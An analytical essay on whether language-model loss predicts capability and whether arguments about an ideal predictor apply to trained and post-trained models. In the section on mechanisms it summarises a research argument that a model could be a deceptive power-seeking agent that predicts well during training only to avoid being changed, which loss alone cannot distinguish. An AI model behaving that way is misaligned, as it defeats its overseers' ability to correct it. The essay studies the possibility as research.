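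For code, scores rise roughly exponentially as loss falls. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found no clear correlation when it applied the 2024 method to newer code models. It then used a broader set of tests, covering several programming languages and tasks such as repairing and explaining code, and the logarithm of the overall score fell close to a straight line against loss, with a correlation of −0.956. Equal reductions in loss therefore multiply the score by about the same factor. If one reduction raises a score from 20% to 30%, the next equal reduction raises it from 30% to 45%. This fits Gwern's view that later reductions are worth more, though the pattern has to end before scores reach 100%.

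Part of the problem with the earlier method was formatting. On one test, the scoring software could not extract any code from 136 answers by the model StarCoder2-3B. After brief training on at most 4,995 correctly formatted examples, the number fell to one. Xuyang and colleagues designed this training to add no new knowledge, so most of those failures were weak evidence about how well the model could program.

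### Equal loss with unequal skill

When models have similar losses, their scores are harder to predict from loss. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) finds that publicly available models with the same average loss on a task's validation text can perform differently on the task. It attributes this to averaging, which weights every token equally, and proposes giving more weight to the tokens that matter for a particular ability.

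Training and design choices can also lower a model's loss without improving its skill. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small. Models with lower loss usually did better on later tasks, but in three of the groups some did worse. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes two models trained on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 64 wide layers and one with 256 narrow layers. The 64-layer model had a clearly lower training loss but scored slightly worse on tests. These exceptions are compatible with the strong correlations across 31 models because they involve much smaller differences in loss.

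*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason for such exceptions. Suppose every problem has exactly one right answer. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 50% on every problem. Model B gives it a probability of 100% on 95% of problems and one in a million on the other 5%. Both models have an average loss of 0.69 nats per answer. With one attempt per problem, A solves 50% and B solves 95%. With ten attempts and a reliable way to recognize a right answer, A solves 99.9% and B still solves only 95%.

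The average loss does not show that B has almost no chance of solving some problems. Chen and colleagues therefore measure how often a model assigns a good response at most 1/N of its true probability, and prove that this frequency determines how well the model can do with about N attempts. They also trained small models on an artificial reasoning task about graphs. As training continued, the models' divergence from the true distribution kept shrinking, but their chance of succeeding within many attempts sometimes fell.

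### Why code and proofs differ from open-ended writing

Average loss also combines tasks with very different amounts of unavoidable uncertainty. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that each kind of task has its own limit, which no increase in model size can remove. Let X be the request and Y the desired output. The limit, which he calls the reliability ceiling, is

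R* = 1 − H(Y|X)/H(Y).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before seeing the request, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty after seeing it. If four outputs are equally likely beforehand and the request narrows them to two, the uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1 and the ceiling is 0.5. The proof uses the fact that a model's only input is the request, so its output cannot contain more information about Y than the request does.

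Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from missing facts, such as the rest of a codebase or a patient's test results, which a model can get by retrieving documents or asking questions. The rest comes from matters of taste, which have no fixed answer. Majumdar gives formal proofs and fully specified programs a ceiling of 1. Factual questions can reach 1 with enough context, but creative writing never can.

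Even a fully specified program can be written in many ways, with different variable names and layouts. A model therefore cannot predict the exact tokens, and its loss on code has a floor above zero. But any version that works will pass the tests, so the success rate can still approach 100% despite this floor. Likewise, a proof checker accepts any valid proof.

Majumdar counts all working programs as equivalent but doesn't treat good stories the same way. A writer asked for a story about a lighthouse could produce millions of good ones, and a model doesn't need to guess which one the writer would have chosen. If readers agreed on which stories were good, the ceiling for writing could also be close to 1. The more important difference may be that people can define and check success much more precisely for code and proofs than for stories.

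Test results are consistent with either explanation. Majumdar looked at tests on which the five best models have nearly the same score, a sign that progress has stalled. The best scores are almost perfect on mathematics tests of this kind but well below the maximum on most writing tests. The lower writing scores could reflect a real limit on how well models write, or disagreement among the people and programs that grade the writing.

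He also argues that mistakes spread less in code than in poems, because most dependencies in code are between nearby tokens and a checker can catch an error soon after it occurs. An early mistake in a poem can spoil the rhyme or theme of the whole. This is plausible, but his evidence comes from sequences of only 32 tokens, and his formal results don't show that reliability decays more slowly with length for code. They allow exponential decay in both cases.

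### Where recent gains came from

Because software can check code and proofs, developers can train models directly on whether they succeed. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Reasoning models, which developers train this way, also write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

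These methods have produced large gains without lowering pretraining loss. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, a report by industry analysts, states that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, post-training and longer reasoning account for essentially all of the gains over the 18 months those models span.

In *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, Toby Ord tries to separate the effect of longer reasoning from the other effects of RL. He plots an RL-trained model's scores against the number of tokens it writes, and the score rises by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in tokens. The base model writes much less, and its score is only slightly below this trend. Two other tests show the same pattern. RL therefore seems to add little at a fixed length, with most of the gain coming from writing more.

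Ord's related essay *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much computing when the model answers typically takes 10,000 times as much RL training. On that estimate, a tenfold increase in RL training yields half the gain of a tenfold increase in reasoning. If developers had also scaled up RL by half as many factors of ten as reasoning, RL would account for a fifth of the combined gain and longer reasoning for four fifths.

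That split is only an illustration, and the two causes are hard to separate. The summary of the essay in *How well does RL scale* attributes most of the gains from RL to models learning to use longer reasoning productively, so the benefit of writing more depends on the training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* disputes Ord's pessimism about future progress, arguing that harder tasks often need more steps anyway and that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly.

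There is no comparable breakdown for the strongest models of late 2026. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems, so newer models may also have benefited from lower loss. When a developer changes the base model, the post-training and the length of reasoning all at once, outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

Pretraining may still have supplied much of the ability that RL brings out. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reviews evidence on both sides. In some studies, base models given enough attempts solved many of the same problems as their RL-trained versions, which suggests that RL mostly made existing abilities more reliable. In another, RL taught models to combine skills in ways they had not learned before.

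Qu's own experiments with three small models suggest that the result depends on the starting point. Some models could do every step of a task but never produced a complete solution during RL, so they had no successes to learn from and did not improve. After a modest amount of training on complete solutions, they improved greatly with RL. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts may therefore be far more useful to a developer than one that never solves it, though their average losses could be almost identical.

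The record since 2021 supports nostalgebraist's argument about loss. Skill rose greatly while the base model's loss stayed the same. Even where loss and test scores are closely related, some abilities appeared only after loss fell below a threshold that was not visible in earlier scores. His forecast that models would remain weak at abstract reasoning was wrong, at least for models with RL and long reasoning, which can often complete programming work that would take a skilled person a day.

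Gwern's forecast of what AI systems would be able to do was much better. In 2020 he asked whether developers would put a large pretrained model inside an RL agent and train it on thousands of tasks, including coding, which is roughly what they later did. But many of the recent gains came from that second stage of training, so they are not evidence that the last fractions of a bit of loss hold the deepest abilities.

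## When claims about an ideal predictor carry over to a trained model

Gwern's argument about the last bits is one of several that reason from a predictor nobody has built. Their general form is:

1. Training lowers a model's loss.
2. An ideal predictor, which has zero excess loss, would have some property P.
3. A well-trained model therefore has P, or nearly has it.

P might be an ability such as reasoning, a kind of behavior such as writing like a person, or a way of working such as relying on an internal picture of the world. The online essay *The Limit of Language Models* gives a plain version, arguing that language models can in the limit learn "the universe" and that text prediction can therefore scale to superintelligence.

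The conclusion requires a third premise, that a predictor close to the ideal in loss is also close to it in property P. This is true of only some properties.

### Limits and training pressure

Writers who reason from an ideal predictor to a trained model often combine two kinds of claim. Claims about the limit describe a predictor with zero excess loss. Claims about training pressure describe which changes would lower a model's current loss, so they can be true of a model that is far from ideal.

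*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, argued that if loss kept falling toward its limit, a model would have to learn every pattern in language, including common sense and the pursuit of goals. People could then use it to generate text about situations that never happened, much as they use the laws of physics to calculate what would happen under new conditions. These claims are about the limit, and janus left open whether current methods could approach it, since some of the necessary predictions might be too hard to learn, or the available text might contain too little information to make them.

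The essay's claims about training pressure don't depend on how low the loss is. During pretraining, a model predicts existing text and never its own output, so training doesn't reward it for writing text that would make later predictions easier. Training also doesn't reward pursuing any single goal, because the text records people with many conflicting goals. But a trained model could still have goals that training did not reward, and janus applied the theory only to models that had adopted the prediction objective.

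In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2023) argued that training on human text need not limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Someone can easily make a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors, but a model reading from left to right has to factor each product to predict what follows. A model also has to predict experimental results that scientists only had to observe and report. An author may spend days on a passage that a model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. In each case, an ability beyond the human level would lower the model's loss.

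Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* makes a correct claim about training pressure. Some readers thought he was comparing the difficulty of perfect prediction with the difficulty of being human. He replied in the comments that he had meant only to refute the supposed human ceiling on a model's ability. Another commenter explained that the essay was about the direction in which the loss pushes a model of roughly human ability, not about the minimum of the loss.

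Training pressure may still have no effect in practice. One commenter imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which a player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption. A program that wins a third of its games has learned nothing about codebreaking, so we can't infer what the program can do from the difficulty of perfect play. Another commenter argued that a model with limited resources will use them where they lower the loss most. It would use few of them to predict a list of apparently random numbers, even if a sufficiently powerful mind could predict the list.

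The list of primes also shows that the entropy of text may be lower than any practical model can reach. If the list always gives the smaller prime first, the product determines both factors, so they add no entropy. For a product 2,048 binary digits long, a model that can't factor it has a surprise of about 1,000 bits at the first prime. The ideal predictor can factor it because its definition puts no limit on computing. A model's loss could therefore level off permanently while the model still lacked some of the ideal predictor's abilities.

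Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, asked how people could safely use a very capable language model for difficult work, such as AI safety research. They assumed that the model infers what state of the world probably produced the text so far, then predicts what that world would produce next. A user who wants good research would describe a situation in which people were likely to produce it, and have the model continue the text.

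They support this picture partly with a limit argument. What people write depends on their surroundings, so a sufficiently good predictor must know about both the author and the world. But they don't expect a real model to simulate the whole world perfectly. Knowing more about distant events improves predictions very little, so they expect training to produce a detailed picture of the writer's immediate surroundings and a rougher one of everything else.

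### From small excess loss to similar behavior

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how differently a model with a given excess loss can behave from an ideal predictor. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance is zero if the distributions are identical and one if they have no outcomes in common. With the KL divergence in nats,

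total variation ≤ √(KL/2).

The inequality also holds for averages over contexts, so the average total variation at a single token is at most the square root of half the excess loss. For a longer passage, the bound is the square root of half the sum of the divergences at each token. The bound is useless once it reaches one, because total variation can't exceed one.

| Excess loss (nats per token) | Bound for one token | Length at which the bound reaches one |
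|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.54 | 3 tokens |
| 0.07 | 0.19 | 29 tokens |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 200 tokens |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 2,000 tokens |

At 4.5 bytes per token, the central estimate of the gap between the model and the entropy of text is 0.58 for the 9.7-billion-parameter Delphi model and 0.07 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. A model with a gap of 0.58 could give more than half its probability to the wrong tokens. With a gap of 0.01, a model's probability for any set of tokens is on average within seven percentage points of the true one, which is close enough for many claims about average behavior on ordinary text, such as how often the next word is a verb, to carry over.

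A small divergence constrains the probabilities of rare events much less than those of common ones. Suppose the divergence at some point in a text is 0.01 nats. If a continuation has a true probability of 30%, the model must give it between about 24% and 37%. If its true probability is one in 1,000, the model could give it anything from about one in 60 million to one in 75. So if people do something occasionally, a model might almost never do it, or might do it more than ten times as often, with hardly any effect on its loss.

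The inequality is also uninformative for long passages. Over 1,000 tokens, an excess of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats, which gives a bound of 2.2, although the distance can't exceed 1. A sharper inequality, by Bretagnolle and Huber, gives 0.99998, which is no more useful. The imagined model that puts 1% of its probability on nonsense at every step does differ this much from the ideal predictor. *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* likewise argues that a system can be very good at prediction and very bad at generating plausible text.

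Pinsker's inequality guarantees a total variation of at most 0.1 over 1,000 tokens only if the excess is at most 0.00002 nats per token. The central estimate of the excess for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base is more than 3,000 times that. janus expected generated text to become statistically indistinguishable from the training text as models approached the ideal. This is true in the limit, but it is not guaranteed for the long passages that current models write.

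A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued, crediting the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that each token a model generates takes it slightly further from the human text it learned to predict. In a chess commentary, for example, a model might write that a player has lost a queen when the queen is still on the board, and then continue as if that were true. Others replied that people also make mistakes as they write and then correct them, and that a reliable enough model might do the same. One suggested having a model play several games in a row to see whether the later games were worse.

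Measuring loss on human text can't settle this disagreement. Models that now complete a day's programming work must often recover from errors, but they have also had extensive post-training.

A model can do well even when the bound on its errors is too weak to be useful. Chen and colleagues proved a general limit on how often a model assigns a good response at most 1/N of its true probability. The limit is the divergence over the whole response divided by ln(N/e). With a divergence of 10 nats, the limit falls to 10% only when N reaches about 10⁴⁴. In their experiments on graph problems, trained models did far better than this guarantee. The divergence grew in proportion to problem length, but the share of good responses to which the models gave too little probability did not depend on length.

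A model may be reliable at long tasks even though nobody could have inferred this from its loss. Suppose an event occurs once in 1,000 times, and a model is trained on only 100 examples. There is about a 90% chance that none of them includes the event. If the model then gives the event zero probability, its divergence from the true distribution is infinite, but it will be wrong only about once in 1,000 times.

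### Text unlike the training text

Excess loss weights each context by how often it occurs. Very rare contexts therefore hardly affect it, and contexts that never occur don't affect it at all.

The ideal predictor's behavior is undefined for contexts that never occur. The true probability of a continuation is how often it follows a given context, and a context the source never produces has no such frequency. Two predictors could both have zero excess loss and still give opposite answers in these contexts. The second premise of the limit argument then fails, because there is no single ideal predictor whose properties a trained model could share. janus raised a version of this problem, noting that many different rules might fit a limited set of training text equally well and disagree elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that if people know only that a model was trained on prediction,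 they can't safely use it for anything, because it "could have arbitrary behavior off-distribution".

One example from Hubinger and colleagues is a request for an article from 2050. The training text contains no real articles from that year, though it may contain stories and forecasts presented as such. A model could fit the training text either by trying to predict what people will actually write in 2050 or by writing what a present-day author would invent. Hubinger and colleagues thought that models of the time mostly did the second.

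In informal tests, Hubinger and colleagues asked an early GPT-3.5 model to judge whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But it could also reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. These results suggest that the model did not treat future dates consistently. Hubinger and colleagues proposed labeling each training document with its date and web address, so that users could directly request text with a future date. This might help, but the model would still have to generalize to dates it had never seen.

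Trained models respond sensibly to many prompts that never appeared in their training text. janus attributed this to the way language combines familiar parts into new meanings, which rewards a model for learning the parts and how they fit together. People know from using the models that their behavior on new text is not arbitrary, but they could not have deduced this from the loss.

### Different mechanisms with the same loss

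Suppose a training text contains only sums of two-digit numbers. One model memorizes every answer, while another adds digit by digit and carries. Both predict the text perfectly, but only the second can add longer numbers. So even zero excess loss is not enough to establish that a trained model works in a particular way.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't answer the reverse question, though an ideal predictor trained on the same statements would also make "B is A" more likely. Some newer training methods fix this behavior, but Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found signs in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that models trained this way store the two directions as separate facts. Someone who saw only the correct answers might assume that the models had learned a single fact they could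 use in both directions.

Much of the dispute over *Simulators* comes from the difference between behavior and mechanism. One reviewer objected that models cannot predict all text by simulating how its author produced it. For example, a web page might give a hash, a scrambled code calculated from a message, and then the message. The author calculated the hash from the message, but a model reading the page in order has to predict the message from the hash, and simulating the author's steps would not help it do that. Defenders of the essay replied that janus had meant something weaker. When a model generates text token by token, the text is the state of a simulated world and the model supplies the rule for what happens next. This describes what the model does, whatever happens inside it. A low loss is some evidence that the rule is accurate, but not that the model contains a simulation of the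 author.

Hubinger and colleagues listed nine possibilities for how a language model might work internally. They dismissed four because they expected them to predict too poorly in very capable models:

- a loose collection of rules of thumb
- a model of which tokens follow which
- a simulator that chooses from a set of human characters
- an agent that pursues a substitute goal, such as grammatical text

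This is another limit argument, so it is more convincing for models with very low loss than for models that could still be using rules of thumb.

The five remaining possibilities include a predictor that models the world and a deceptive agent that wants power. The agent would predict well during training only to avoid being changed by it. Both could have exactly the same loss, so developers could not tell from a further fall in loss which one they had built. Hubinger and colleagues considered the predictor more likely, because prediction is a very simple goal for a system that already understands the world. Another simple goal that led to the same behavior would then have little advantage over it.

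They were not confident in this argument. The model also has to learn which source of text it is predicting, and a deceptive agent might avoid storing that information by working it out when needed. They therefore wanted researchers to examine models' internal workings directly.

Yudkowsky's essay also argues that predicting text is a different and harder task than being human, so it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as people do. This is weaker than his argument against a human ceiling, because a harder task may still reward human-like methods along the way.

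In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two ways a model might predict the news. It could use its own understanding of events, or it could write out a person's reasoning step by step and reach a good conclusion because the steps are good. He agreed that copying human reasoning would be almost useless to a model near the limit. But he expected AI to transform the world well before models reached that limit, so only evidence from real models could show which method they used.

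### After post-training

The argument's first premise is that training lowers prediction loss. This is true of pretraining, but most people use models that have also gone through post-training. Supervised fine-tuning still trains a model to predict tokens, but on a much narrower collection of text, such as good answers to users' requests. Reinforcement learning has a different objective.

*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) measured the effect of fine-tuning on OLMo 2 models of several sizes. When a model has reached its lowest possible loss on a body of text, its average entropy on that text should equal its loss. Before fine-tuning, the models' entropy equaled their loss on their pretraining text. After fine-tuning, the two were equal on the fine-tuning text but no longer on the pretraining text.

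A model can meet the condition, or be calibrated, without being close to ideal. But a model that fails the condition could predict better, because making all its probabilities slightly more or less extreme would lower its loss. An argument that starts from the ideal predictor of web text therefore applies less directly to a fine-tuned model.

It is harder to tell whether claims about an ideal predictor apply to a model trained with reinforcement learning. A common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to write answers that people rate highly. Hubinger and colleagues considered it plausible but uncertain that the resulting model is still a predictor, which behaves as if its prompt had described a situation in which highly rated answers were likely. They call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. The alternative is that training has produced an agent that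 pursues high ratings or some other goal. The hypothesis could fail, for example, if a model begins by predicting a helpful person, and training then keeps the parts of the model that pursue that person's goals and discards the rest.

A mathematical result gives the hypothesis some support. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the base model. If r(y) is the reward for answer y, π₀ is the base model's distribution and β is the strength of the penalty, the new distribution π should maximize

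average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀).

The best solution is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base model's probabilities as the starting point and the reward as the evidence. Suppose the base model gives answer A a probability of 90% and answer B 10%, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. With β = 0.5, the probability of B rises to 45%, so the base model's preferred answer is still more likely. With β = 0.1, it rises to 99.96%, and the base model's preference has almost no effect.

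The formula describes the best possible solution, so applying it to a real model is also a limit argument. It describes only the model's answers, which an agent pursuing high ratings could also give. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that penalties of this kind, or mixing pretraining text into the later training, could help a model remain a general predictor.

An argument about an ideal predictor now covers only part of how developers build a model. Developers still start from base models, though, so readers who think post-training has made the debate obsolete overstate the case. One of them, in a later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, called the abilities of a model trained only on human text "academic in 2024" because developers were already using RLHF and AI-generated data.

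A 2026 essay, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, argues that describing AI as just a next-token predictor confuses levels, and that at the level where this is true of AI, people are also just predictors of their next sensory input. The essay is aimed at people who dismiss AI on these grounds, but the same reasoning counts against optimists who infer from the training objective that a model must be a harmless predictor with no goals of its own.

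### What limit arguments can establish

Critics also object to reasoning from unlimited optimization in general. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that the powers of an implausibly good predictor are no evidence of whether plausible models would be dangerous, and that anyone worried about such a predictor should first show that real architectures, with realistic amounts of data, could come close to it. Another wrote that knowing what a loss function would "like" a system to do helps very little in predicting what it will do. The commenter compared this to lottery numbers, which people would like to predict and some try to, though knowing this doesn't help anyone understand how people think.

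These objections are strong against using the ideal predictor to describe an existing model, but weaker against Yudkowsky's main point, that human text doesn't set a ceiling on what training rewards. To show this, he needs only one kind of text on which better-than-human ability would lower the loss, and he gives several. No model has to come near the limit for his argument to work. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* repeats the argument for readers who still believe in the ceiling. Models have already passed the human level at next-token prediction, the task they are trained on, though not necessarily at any other task.

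Limit arguments can also suggest what to test. If a model predicts what the author of a text would write next, it should give worse answers when the prompt looks like the work of a careless author. janus used this idea to explain why better prompts kept revealing abilities that earlier tests of GPT-3 had missed. *Lenses, metaphors and meaning* defends idealized descriptions on similar grounds. It argues that people reason from some picture of AI whether or not they state it, and that stating it makes it easier to find where it does and doesn't apply.

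The arguments should also become more accurate as excess loss falls. Claims about behavior would carry over first for common events in short passages, and later for rarer events and longer passages. Lower loss would also rule out more mechanisms that predict poorly, but not those that predict equally well.

The entropy of text is uncertain, so it is hard to say how close the best models are to ideal predictors. Across the plausible range of excess loss for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the upper bound on the share of probability it misplaces at a typical token runs from zero to 0.41. If the excess loss were zero, the model would be an ideal predictor of ordinary web text.
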